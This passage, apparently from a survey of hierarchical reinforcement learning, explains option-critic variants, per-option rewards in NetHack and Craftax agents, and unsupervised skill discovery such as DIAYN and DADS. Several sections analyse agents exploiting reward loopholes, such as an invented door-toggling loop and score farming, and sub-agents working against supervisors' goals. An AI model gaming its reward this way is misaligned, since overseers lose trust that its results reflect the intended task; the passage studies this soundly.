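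That result supports predictability as a way to get useful options, but predictable options need not match the intended skills. An option that goes to an arbitrary cell can be as predictable as one that goes to a doorway, and the planner can benefit from both. An option that walks into a corner and stops there can also be predictable. Two options may share an end point, because the objective treats each option separately. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention a term that would reward options for ending in different places, but they left it out to keep the method simple.

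The method also requires every option to eventually stop, because an option that never stops has no final states whose entropy could be measured. The learned options did stop in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues say that guaranteeing this in general is an open problem.

### Limits on where an option applies

Unlike option-critic, some methods also learn where an option should start. Kamat and Precup cite *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) as an example. It replaces the yes-or-no initiation set with an interest function, which gives each option a number in each state, called its interest. The high-level policy favours options with higher interest. In the simplest form, the agent multiplies each option's usual selection probability by its interest and rescales the results to add up to 1. If options A and B are equally likely at first and have interests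 of 0.9 and 0.3 in a state, their new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

Attention restricts options by limiting how much of the observation each one uses. For example, an option that receives only the cup's position relative to the gripper cannot learn to steer towards the table. Abdulhai's state-abstracted option-critic works similarly.

Whether these limits produce the intended skills depends on whether a designer sets them or the agent learns them. If a designer gives option A high interest only in the first two stages of the cup task and option B only in the last two, the designer has largely specified how the options divide the task. If the agent learns the interests from the task reward, it can just as well give A high interest in the first and third stages and B in the second and fourth, because both divisions earn the same return. Learned attention has the same weakness when either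 option could work using several different parts of the observation.

Limiting where an option can start also doesn't limit where it can continue. If option A starts at the grasp, it can keep running while the robot carries and releases the cup, unless its termination function stops it. If an interest function only lowers the probability of an unsuitable option, the agent may still pick it.

### Options that differ

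Kamat and Precup tackle near-copies by rewarding differences between options. Their first method, Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic (DEOC), trains the agent on a mixture of the task reward R and a bonus:

(1 − τ) R + τ R_bonus(s)

The bonus measures how much the options' action probabilities differ in state s, and τ sets its weight. If the measure is a cross-entropy, the bonus is 0.33 when two options both go left with probability 0.9, and 2.08 when one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

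In the published pseudocode, the bonus depends on the state but not on the agent's action there, so on average it does not favour one action over another in that state. It leads the agent to favour actions that reach states where the options already differ, which is a weaker effect than pushing the options apart directly.

DEOC learned faster and performed better than option-critic on simulated robots, but one option could still dominate. On a two-legged walker task, performance fell late in training under both methods. Kamat and Precup attribute this to the termination gradient, which DEOC leaves unchanged. The neglected option received little training, so the agent lost control of the robot whenever noise in the estimates led it to choose that option.

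The second method, TDEOC, therefore also replaces the termination objective. It maximises the average of βₒ(s) D(s), where D(s) is the bonus in state s minus its average over recent experience, divided by its standard deviation. If the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a state with a bonus of 1.6 gets D = +2, so options become more likely to stop there. A state with a bonus of 0.4 gets D = −1, so options become less likely to stop there. Because D compares states with one another, it cannot be positive everywhere, which discourages options from stopping at every step.

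In the four-rooms grid, TDEOC and option-critic learned the first task at almost the same speed. After the goal moved, TDEOC recovered faster, with a difference of almost 70 steps, averaged over 300 runs with four options. In both methods, options were more likely to stop near doorways. On the simulated robots, TDEOC kept using both of its options and outperformed option-critic and PPO, averaged over 20 runs. It learned more slowly at first because it had to train two useful options instead of one, and adding more options slowed it further.

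Some of the resulting options are easy to describe. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end, the options stopped in the stem, before the agent had committed to a goal, and a single option then took it the rest of the way. In a task where the agent had to find a box in a room, one option turned on the spot until the box came into view, and the other moved towards it. Kamat and Precup illustrate these behaviours with sample runs, so it isn't clear how consistent the behaviours are. In a hopping robot, the options stopped while the robot was in the air and worked together to prepare for landing, which is harder to describe as two separate skills.

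The bonus rewards any difference in actions, including differences no designer wants. Fast and slow options count as different, and so do left and right ones. In the cup task, the bonus is highest if the idle option in each state is more likely to take the wrong action. The bonus eliminates solutions in which A and B are identical, but it rewards an option that is right in one stage and wrong in the next as much as one with a sensible role. It also makes the options less robust if an operator starts one of them in an unusual place.

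### Penalising uncertain outcomes

A constraint can also target how uncertain the results of an option are. *Safe Option-Critic* defines safe behaviour as behaviour that avoids states with highly variable outcomes, and measures this variability with the critic's prediction error δ. The error is the difference between what the critic predicted for an action and what the next reward and state indicate it was worth. Once learning has settled, the errors average zero, so their mean square equals their variance. The new objective is

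Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[δ²]

for the starting state s₀ and option o₀, where ψ sets the strength of the penalty. In the gradient, the penalty makes actions with large squared errors less likely. It affects only the option policies, and the termination gradient stays the same.

The main test was a version of the four rooms with a frozen patch on one of the routes to the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50. Stepping on the frozen patch gave a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15, so the expected reward per step before the goal was the same on both routes. Noise of that size adds about 15² = 225 to the mean squared error. With ψ = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 22.5, almost half the reward for reaching the goal.

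Over 50 trials with four options, the penalty reduced the variation in returns, and agents visited the frozen patch less often. Without the penalty, they used the doorways on both routes about equally. A second test, with two options and a noisy puddle in the middle of an open space, gave a similar result.

The individual options were less reliable than the agent as a whole. Each option avoided the frozen patch from only part of the grid, and the high-level policy compensated by choosing suitable options. *Safe Option-Critic* argues that a hierarchy is safe if all its parts are, but its own agents did not meet that condition. An operator who started one of these options by hand could send the agent across the frozen patch.

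The method also improved scores in three Atari games, where the agents had four options and a deliberation cost of 0.02. The table gives average scores over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | No penalty | Best-scoring penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599) |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212) |
| Qbert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347) |

The spread fell in Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert but not in Amidar. Performance depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. The best value in Qbert was 0.05, and at 0.15 the score fell sharply to 1,478. According to *Safe Option-Critic*, agents with very strong penalties avoided risk so much that they explored too little.

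Variability is only a rough proxy for danger. A cell that always gives −10 points produces no prediction error once the critic has learned its value, so the penalty doesn't apply and only the ordinary return discourages the agent from entering it. A cell that gives either 0 or 20 points incurs the penalty although it never does harm. An option that pushes against a wall until it times out scores well on this measure because its outcome is very predictable, even though nobody intended it as a skill.

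### What constraints on form can secure

Suppose a designer combines several of these constraints in the cup task: both options must run, the robot may switch only once, each option must end in the same state every time it runs, and the two options must prefer different actions in every state. These requirements exclude one-step options, a single option that does everything, and two identical options. A penalty on uncertain outcomes adds nothing because the task has no randomness.

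Adding the extra requirements to a limit of one switch removes only the two assignments in which one option does everything. Of the six that remain, four still switch at the wrong stage. The constraints can secure a limited number of switches, predictable end points and different actions, if training satisfies them. To exclude the four assignments that switch at the wrong stage, the designer would have to tell the algorithm that the first option ends when the robot has grasped the cup.

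## Giving each option its own reward or goal

A designer can specify an option's job by giving it its own reward and rules for where it starts and stops. In the cup task, option A could be "pick up the cup". It may start only when the gripper is empty, and it earns a reward of 1 and stops when the gripper holds the cup. Option B, "deliver the cup", may start only when the robot holds the cup, and it earns its reward for letting go of the cup at the table. Of the 16 ways to divide the four states between the options, the start and stop rules allow only the intended one, so the labels can't be swapped. The rewards then train each option to do its half of the task.

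### Two training loops

Training uses two nested loops over the same experience. At each step of the inner loop, the running option picks an action, and the algorithm updates that option's policy with a reward from the option's own reward function. The outer loop runs once per option. The high-level policy picks an option, and the algorithm trains the high-level policy on the sum of the task rewards that the agent collects while the option runs.

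Suppose a game agent has an option called Score, whose reward is the change in points, and one called Health, whose reward is the change in health. The task reward is also the change in points. Each option runs for four steps:

| Running option | Points gained | Change in health | Reward for the option | Reward for the high-level policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0 | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 40 | −5 | 40 | 40 |

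The Health option learns from its gain of 3 units of health, even though the agent earned no points. The Score option is not penalized for losing 5 units of health. The high-level policy gets no immediate reward for choosing Health, but it can learn to choose it because a healthy agent survives to earn more points later.

In option-critic, an option's value includes all the rewards the agent receives after the option stops. With separate option rewards, the algorithm can estimate an option's value without depending on what later options do. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* estimates each option's value as if that option would run for the rest of the episode. If another option takes over, the algorithm uses the first option's value estimate in place of the rewards it would have gone on to collect. For example, if the Health option receives rewards of 1 and then 0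 before a switch, its value estimate at the switch is 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

Giving each option its own reward also determines how to divide experience among the options. Each step trains the option that ran, using that option's reward. Other options affect its training mainly by determining which states it practises in and by changing any network weights they share with it.

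### Earlier hierarchies written by hand

Designers were specifying hierarchies in this way in the 1990s. In Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997), the designer writes a partial program made of small state machines that can call one another. The program fixes most of the behaviour, and the agent learns what to do only at the points the designer has marked as choices.

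Dietterich's MAXQ method (2000) divides a task into a tree of named subtasks. Each subtask has a stopping condition and can have an extra reward for stopping in a desirable state. In the main example, a taxi has one subtask for getting a passenger and another for delivering the passenger, and both call a third for driving to a location. Dietterich also pointed out that every subtask can have the best policy for its own goal while the agent as a whole does worse than it could. For example, a subtask for leaving a room with two doors takes the nearer one, even if the other is closer to the final goal.

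### Scalable Option Learning

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through randomly generated levels, fights monsters and collects equipment. A successful game often lasts tens of thousands of steps. Learning to play typically takes billions of steps, and earlier option methods were too slow to process that many. *Scalable Option Learning* introduced a faster algorithm, SOL. It uses one network for the high-level policy and all the options, and an extra input selects which of them the network represents. SOL ran about 35 to 580 times as fast as four earlier hierarchical implementations and at 86% of the speed of an agent without options.

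In SOL, the high-level policy picks both an option and how long to run it, instead of using a learned termination function. The duration is a power of two from 1 to 128 steps. The designer therefore specifies what each option is rewarded for but not when it should end.

The experiments compared SOL with three other agents. The first had no options and learned from the task reward. The second had no options but received the option rewards on top of the task reward. The third had SOL's hierarchy, but every option learned from the task reward. These comparisons help separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of the designer's extra knowledge.

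Two small games tested whether the agents could switch behaviour at the right time:

- In ZombieHorde, the agent faces more zombies than it can fight at once and has to retreat to a temple to heal. Healing takes about ten steps per unit of health and earns nothing. SOL's options were Score and Health. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, and SOL did considerably better.
- In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold, worth 1 point a piece, or take a staircase, which gives 20 points and ends the game. Doing only one of these earns 20 points. The best plan is to spend 16 steps collecting 8 pieces and the other 24 walking to the stairs, for 28 points. SOL came close to 28, and its high-level policy learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps.

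In the full game, the task reward was the NetHack score, and SOL again had a Score and a Health option. Each agent trained for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks, and the results cover five runs. SOL scored higher than the other three agents, which did about equally well. The pattern was the same with two other starting characters. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did.

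On these tasks, neither the hierarchy nor the extra rewards helped much alone. In the full game, each option's behavior matched its name and its reward. The Score option gained more points and lost health, while the Health option gained fewer points and recovered health.

An operator could still misread the options' names. At the lowest experience level, the high-level policy chose Health 96% of the time. While running Health, the agent didn't look for monsters, but it fought those that attacked and gained experience from the fights. Someone who took "Health" to mean "rest" wouldn't expect this, but the reward specifies only a result, and killing an attacker is a reasonable way to protect one's health.

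### Mixing the rewards

SOL can pursue only one of the predefined rewards at a time. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, let the high-level policy mix them. In their method, HBS, the high-level policy gives each reward a weight between 0 and 1, and a single lower-level policy takes the weights as input and maximises

ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + … + ρₙRₙ

where R₁ to Rₙ are the predefined rewards and ρ₁ to ρₙ are their weights. The NetHack agent had five rewards: for revealing new parts of the map, going up a level, improving its armour, eating, and gaining experience. Each weight could apparently take three values, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

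A mixture can produce behaviour that none of its ingredients would. Suppose that the agent can follow a corridor, walk to some food, or take a side passage that offers a bit of both:

| Choice | Exploration reward | Food reward | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Food | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Side passage | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An option rewarded only for exploration would take the corridor, and one rewarded only for food would walk to the food. With equal weights on the two rewards, the agent takes the side passage. With weights of 0.8 for exploration and 0.2 for food, it takes the corridor.

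A mixture is therefore not a named skill the way "pick up the cup" is. An operator can read the weights and see what the agent is trading off, but can't work out what it will do without knowing the options available in each state. Equal weights also did not mean equal importance in the NetHack experiments, because the reward for going up a level was multiplied by 100 and the reward for food by 0.1. Matthews and colleagues also drop the requirement that each reward produce a sensible policy by itself. They treat the rewards as directions in a space of behaviours, and want each one to add behaviours that the others can't produce.

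The mixtures did help performance. Agents were rewarded for revealing the map. Each method had five runs of 40 billion steps. HBS learned more slowly than the other agents at first, overtook them at around 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score. It also reached Sokoban, a side branch that players can enter only by going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent. As the number of rewards rose from two to five, HBS generally improved while SOL got worse.

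In the small games, by contrast, SOL learned more slowly with two irrelevant options added but eventually caught up. The NetHack agents may have needed more time, or a larger set of options may do lasting harm in a harder game.

### Long-term reasoning or exploration?

A common argument for hierarchy is that it lets an agent reason further ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by changing the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps, and 0.9995 gives roughly 2,000.

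A PPO agent without options improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, so planning ahead matters in NetHack. Above 0.9995, its performance collapsed, probably because estimates of such distant returns are very noisy. The HBS experiments kept the lower-level policy's discount factor at 0.999 and varied only the high-level policy's, which had little effect. Even with a high-level discount factor near 0.99, HBS did better than PPO at 0.9995.

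*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* concludes in its abstract that the benefit of hierarchy comes from increased exploration instead of long-term reasoning, but its discussion says only that the gains "could come from" better exploration. The evidence fits the weaker claim better. The test shows that HBS doesn't need a far-sighted high-level policy, but the lower-level policy still had an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. The case for exploration rests mainly on ruling out long-term reasoning and on the gains from adding rewards. A direct test would have to vary how much the agents explored while holding the rest constant.

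The agents could use NetHack's full set of commands, which let them wait and heal for 99 turns with three key presses. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the need for long-term credit assignment. Long-term credit assignment may matter more in ZombieHorde, where healing takes many separate steps.

If exploration is the main benefit, the options don't have to be meaningful to a person. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a designer using HBS can offer rewards that might be useful and let the high-level policy learn when to apply each one. Better exploration is a good reason to predefine rewards, but it is a different reason from wanting to know what the agent is doing.

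### Rewards from descriptions in language

SOL and HBS assume that someone can write the option rewards. Health and gold are numbers in NetHack's observations, so a reward for either takes a line or two of code. A reward for dealing sensibly with a shopkeeper is much harder to write. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to judge which situations fit a description of the skill.

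They named five skills. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and Ascender find stairs and go down or up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. They then built the agent in four steps:

1. For each skill, a language model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) reads pairs of short descriptions of play and picks the one that better fits the skill. A reward function learns to predict these choices. If it gives two situations rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the model prefers the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73.
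2. A larger model with 405 billion parameters writes code for where each skill may start and when it stops.
3. The larger model also writes a program that chooses among the skills during training, based on the designer's description of a sensible routine.
4. Reinforcement learning trains each skill on its own reward.

For a new task, the larger model writes another program that combines the finished skills, without further training. The task reward therefore doesn't train any part of this agent, including its high-level policy.

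The table shows how often agents reached three places in NetHack. Motif is an earlier method that trains a single policy on one reward from a language model. The last column shows results for an agent trained with PPO on both the task reward and the game score.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

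On three tasks that chained several goals, MaestroMotif succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time, while the other methods that could take language instructions never succeeded. Part of this advantage could have come from the designers' knowledge of the game, which went into the skill descriptions. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues gave the same information to Motif and to a language model that played the game directly, and neither improved noticeably.

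They also found that skills with separate rewards still need to be trained in the same episodes. When each episode trained only one skill, the rewards for most skills did not increase. For instance, the agent can't practise the Merchant skill until it reaches a shop, which requires exploring and using stairs. When several skills ran in the same episode, the agent learned the easier ones first and used them to reach places where it could learn the harder ones.

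MaestroMotif comes closer than SOL to determining what a skill means, because its designers describe in words when each skill starts, when it stops and what it is for. However, these words shape the reward only through the language model's preferences. The results in the table show whether the combined agent reached its destination, so they are only indirect evidence that a skill such as the Merchant behaves as described.

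### Loopholes in an option's reward

Training an option on its own reward only pushes it towards earning more of that reward. If the reward differs from what the designer meant, the option can earn a high reward and still be the wrong skill.

As an invented example, suppose a designer wants a "use the door" option and gives it a reward of 1 whenever the door changes state. The designer imagines the robot opening the door once. Shutting it and opening it again also earns the reward, so the robot can stand in the doorway and do this forever. With γ = 0.9, and if opening or shutting takes one step, the return depends on the exact reward as follows:

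| Reward | Open the door once | Open and shut it at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any change | 1 | 10 |
| 1 for any change, reduced for recent repeats | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 for opening, −1 for shutting | 1 | 0.53 |

The second row uses a correction from MaestroMotif, which divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the same observation has appeared in the last 20 steps. The second opening is then worth 1/8 and the third 1/27. Repeating therefore earns much less, but in this example it still earns more than opening the door once. The reward in the third row removes the incentive to repeat because every shutting cancels an opening. SOL's rewards for changes in health work similarly, since an agent that gets hurt to heal gains nothing overall.

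A stop rule that ends the option when the door opens would also prevent the loop within a single run. The loop might still occur across runs, because the high-level policy could shut the door with another option and start this one again. The policy would learn to do this only if it earned more task reward that way.

The prompts in MaestroMotif also rule out some behaviours. The Discoverer should find gold and scrolls but not drop them, the Merchant should not steal, and the Worshipper should use altars to identify items rather than to pray. All skills must avoid angering the player's god. These instructions are presumably there to close loopholes that the designers foresaw or observed. For example, an agent rewarded for picking things up could keep dropping them and picking them up again. A designer has to think of each exclusion, and a new environment may need others.

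NetHack's reward can also differ from what people want. The game's score is a poor measure of progress because, as Matthews and colleagues point out, an agent can keep raising it by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. SOL's Score option used the change in this score as its reward. The SOL agent did explore deeper once it was stronger, but the option's reward did not rule out staying on the first level to raise the score.

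### Side effects that the reward omits

A reward can specify the right goal without accounting for damage done on the way. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALAR* that an option trained alone on its own reward is not rewarded for saving resources or leaving the agent in a good position for the next option.

Their solution is to let later rewards count towards earlier options. Suppose an option for collecting iron can rush past a monster and reach the ore on the fourth step, or take a safe route and reach it on the sixth. The next option earns a reward of 1 five steps later, but the agent survives the rush only one time in five. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

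| Route | Option's own reward | Own reward plus the next option's |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Safe | 0.59 | 0.94 |

If the option learns only from its own reward, it rushes, but if later rewards also count, it takes the safe route. Most designers would want the safe route, but counting later rewards gives up some of the separation that made option rewards attractive. How the option collects iron now depends on which option follows it, so replacing that later option could change how the iron is collected. SOL keeps option values separate and has the opposite problem, since the Score option has no direct incentive to avoid injuries that the Health option will have to repair.

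### Mistakes in the specification

In SCALAR, a language model writes each skill's reward, the conditions the skill requires and its expected effects. Zabounidis and colleagues criticise MaestroMotif and similar methods as "one-shot" because these methods cannot use the agent's performance to correct a specification. They tested SCALAR in versions of Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and mines diamonds.

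The language model's initial specifications were often wrong. They required 19 units of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before the agent could get a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. They also left out the agent's need to eat, drink and sleep while waiting about 600 steps for a plant to ripen, because the game manual doesn't mention it.

SCALAR shows the model records of the first successful attempts and prompts it to revise the specification. The records have to cover the whole attempt. If a recipe needs three units of iron and the agent starts with two, the agent will occasionally succeed because it finds another unit nearby. A record of only the start and end of that attempt would suggest that two units are enough.

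Without these corrections, success at mining a diamond fell from 88.2% to 67.3%, and success at eating a ripe plant fell from 90.7% to zero. Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training. When the iron pickaxe required two units of iron instead of one, success at mining a diamond was 5.4% with the old specification and 86.1% after SCALAR revised it. When a crafting table required three units of wood instead of two, success was 0.7% before the revision and 86.7% after it.

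These are errors about what a skill requires, and they show up because the agent fails. A loophole may not show up, since an option that exploits its reward looks successful. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) has the same limit. It uses a language model to write skills as short programs, each with a test for success and a list of skills to complete first. It then revises weak skills and keeps the versions that succeed more often, which raised the average success rate of the revised skills from 24.3% to 41.0%. Most of the improvement came from adding missing prerequisites or reordering them. But each skill's own test defines success, so a higher rate can't reveal that the test is wrong.

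A better check uses a definition of success that the skill's author did not write. Bornemann and colleagues did this with 22 achievements built into the simplest version of Craftax. They hid the list from the language model and later matched each achievement to the learned skill with the most similar name. The median success rate was 94.8% and the mean was 67.2%, so many skills did what their names suggested. The mean was lower partly because of hard achievements such as mining diamonds, which had a 16% success rate.

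One skill from a longer experiment resembles the door example. The language model wrote a skill that rewards the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area in a dark mine and placing a torch there. Each torch extends the lit area, so an agent that repeats the skill keeps walking to a new edge and ends up exploring the mine. Bornemann and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and later skills used it to explore. But someone who read only the skill's name, which mentions placing a torch, would not expect the agent to travel through the whole level.

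In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a language model proposes several lists of subgoals, such as "pick up the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal". The method trains an agent with each list and keeps the list that gives the highest average return. The names help a person follow the agent, but they don't affect the selection. If two lists both include an "open the door" skill and one version earns a higher return by ramming the door, the method will keep that list.

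### The cost of a fixed set of skills

Even perfectly specified skills can hold an agent back if the task needs something else. The doorway options in the four-rooms grid had this problem when the goal was in the middle of a room. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the skills available in MaestroMotif may not combine into a good policy for a task.

Matthews and colleagues describe the cost with a result by Fruit and Lazaric (2017). Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has taken T steps, its regret is

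regret in choosing among the options + T × (best possible value − best value with these options)

where the values are averages per step. Learning can reduce the first part. The second part keeps growing as long as the options stay the same. If the best policy earns 1.0 per step and the best use of the options earns 0.9, the agent loses 1,000 after 10,000 steps even if its high-level policy is perfect. In exchange, the high-level policy has far fewer decisions to learn, so a limited set of options can still be better early on.

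Evidence on this trade-off is mixed. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Jong, Hester and Stone found that standard ways of using options improved learning only in limited circumstances.

SCALAR illustrates both sides. In the full version of Craftax, it reached the Gnomish Mines 9.1% of the time, while none of the agents without predefined skills did. But it entered the dungeon, an earlier goal, only 58.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the best of those agents. SCALAR had trained only the skills strictly necessary for getting there, which did not include fighting the monsters above ground. The other agents earned rewards for all kinds of achievements and learned to fight along the way, which helped them later.

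A designer can recover some performance by adding an option that learns from the task reward itself, as SOL did with Score in NetHack. Such an option can in principle learn any behaviour the task needs, but it is hard to tell from the name what the option does, since "Score" covers everything that raises the score. Mixing rewards, as in HBS, also makes more behaviours available and makes them harder to name. In these methods, the designer gets better performance but has less control over what each option does.

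### Supervising an agent through its options

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning could help people supervise agents. They considered tasks where judging the agent's behaviour takes so many resources that a person can do it only occasionally. An agent that needs feedback on every small action would learn very little from so few judgements.

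In this proposal, a top-level agent makes a small number of abstract decisions and receives feedback over long periods. It delegates each decision to a sub-agent and rewards the sub-agent for completing it. The sub-agent can delegate further, down to the level of single actions. Sub-agents get frequent rewards from the level above, so a person has to judge only the top level. If options last 128 steps, for example, the person has about 78 decisions to judge in a game of 10,000 steps.

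SOL and MaestroMotif have part of this structure, although their designers supply the option rewards in advance. HBS comes closer, because its high-level policy sets the reward for the level below by choosing the weights. No experiment had a person supervise the agent through its high-level choices, so none tests the proposal directly.

The proposal depends on the sub-agents' rewards reflecting whether they did their jobs correctly. Amodei and colleagues recognised that a sub-agent might act against the real goals of the agent above it, just as the top-level agent might act against those of its human supervisor. Delegation therefore repeats the problem of specifying a reward at every level. For example, a person who approves the decision "open the door" still needs some assurance that the sub-agent will not break the door down, which a reward for an open door does not provide.

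## Learning varied skills and steering them

Writing a reward for every option requires someone to know in advance which skills the agent will need. Unsupervised skill discovery removes this requirement by having the agent first practise without a task or a task reward, building up a set of distinct behaviours. When it later has a task, it picks from that set or refines one of them. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this idea on a small four-legged robot. It gives the usual argument for variety, which is that a large enough repertoire is likely to contain something useful.

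### Rewarding skills for being recognisable

The best-known method comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and is called DIAYN after the title. A single policy network receives the state together with a skill label z, for instance a number from 1 to 8. Each label then works like an option policy that runs for a whole episode, so there is no termination function to learn. Training repeats four steps:

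1. The algorithm draws a label at random, with every label equally likely, and keeps it for the episode.
2. The agent acts according to the policy for that label.
3. A classifier estimates from each visited state which label the agent was using. The algorithm trains it on the true labels.
4. The policy receives a reward for each state, which is higher if the classifier gave the true label a high probability.

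The reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the classifier's probability for the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/8, and the reward takes values such as these:

| Classifier's probability for the true label | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.125 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.01 | −2.53 |

Any skill earns the maximum reward, log 8 (about 2.08), in a state that identifies the skill perfectly. The formula does not depend on the behaviour's purpose.

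Eysenbach and colleagues derive this reward from the mutual information between states and labels, which measures how much a state reveals about the label. The classifier uses states rather than actions because an action with no visible effect doesn't help an observer tell skills apart. For example, an observer can't tell that a robot arm is squeezing a cup harder if the cup doesn't move. The full objective also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. To remain recognisable while acting randomly, a skill must keep well away from the states that other skills visit.

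DIAYN draws each skill label with equal probability, so all its skills keep training and no high-level policy can stop choosing some of them. This prevents one kind of option collapse. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the probabilities instead. It drew the more varied skills more often, so only they improved, and it soon used only a handful. The same feedback lets one option dominate in option-critic.

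The learned skills were varied. A simulated half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A hopping robot learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though none of its skills walked in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks without receiving the task reward. When Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each of the three robots and trained it further on the task, it learned faster than a policy that started from scratch. That comparison doesn't count the steps used to discover the skills, which is reasonable if practice steps are unlimited or if many tasks reuse the same skills.

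### Recognisable but not intended

Suppose a robot at a table has eight skills. One picks up the cup and another sweeps it onto the floor. A broken cup is at least as easy to recognise as a lifted one, so both skills can earn 2.08 per state. Now suppose all eight skills leave the robot standing still, each with its elbow bent one degree further than the last. If the classifier can read the elbow angle precisely, these skills also earn 2.08.

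Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, consider this a severe shortcoming of DIAYN. Once the classifier can separate the skills perfectly, moving them further apart doesn't increase the reward, and neural networks easily separate tiny numerical differences. Eysenbach and colleagues had seen the problem, so they added the reward for random actions. It helps with the elbow example, because random movements would blur differences of one degree, but it doesn't help with the cup on the floor.

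Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in small grid worlds, the best solution to the objective divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in all the states of its share. The four-rooms grid has 104 cells, so eight skills would get 13 cells each. A share could be half a room, or a strip that winds through a doorway into the next room. The reward fixes the size of the shares but has no term for a specific skill the designer wants, such as "go to the east doorway". Kamat and Precup's diversity bonus has the same weakness.

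### Predictable effects

*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), known as DADS, replaces a classifier based on the current state with a model that predicts the next state from the current one and the skill label. A skill earns a high reward if the model predicts the next state well from that skill's label, and better than it would from the other skills' labels.

In simplified form, the reward compares the next state's probability under the running skill with its average probability over all the skills. If the next state has a probability of 0.8 under the running skill and 0 under the seven others, the average is 0.1 and the reward is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, as before. If the running skill is instead a flip with an erratic landing, the landing position might have a probability of 0.2 under the flip and 0.05 under each of the others. The average is then about 0.069, and the reward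 falls to 1.07.

This matches the half-cheetah results. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* reports that the skills were predictable and stable, and that the objective discouraged flipping because the landing is hard to predict. A planner can also use the prediction model to choose a sequence of skills. But as with the termination critic's predictable end points, a skill can be perfectly predictable and still be unwanted, like sweeping the cup off the table so that it lands on the floor every time.

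In some experiments, the model predicted only the robot's x and y coordinates, so skills had to differ in where they took the robot, and differences in posture no longer counted. The designers ruled out the elbow example by choosing these coordinates, so even a method without rewards or labels can contain a good deal of human guidance.

### Rewarding distance

Many recent methods replace recognisability with distance. They learn a map φ from states to points in a space, and a skill z is a direction in that space. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

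(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is how far the agent moved in the skill's direction. If z points along the first axis and the agent moves from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 1.3), the reward is 0.6. Unlike DIAYN's reward, this one keeps growing as skills move further apart, so skills with tiny differences earn little.

The designer chooses the distance that determines what counts as far. A method called LSD uses the Euclidean distance between state vectors, while METRA uses the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Rho and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance favours easy changes. A robot arm can earn a high reward by waving about without touching the object in front of it.

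Rewarding distance also does little to constrain how the agent travels. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, trained METRA on a simulated cheetah with only camera images as input, and the robot flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. METRA's objective doesn't penalize rolling, which covers ground but might soon break a real robot.

### Steering with preferences

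One way to steer discovery is to ask people which behaviours they like. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) uses people's choices between pairs of trajectories to find desirable regions, and restricts the skills to goals in those regions. An agent can still behave undesirably on the way to such a goal, so *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) applies preferences to the whole trajectory.

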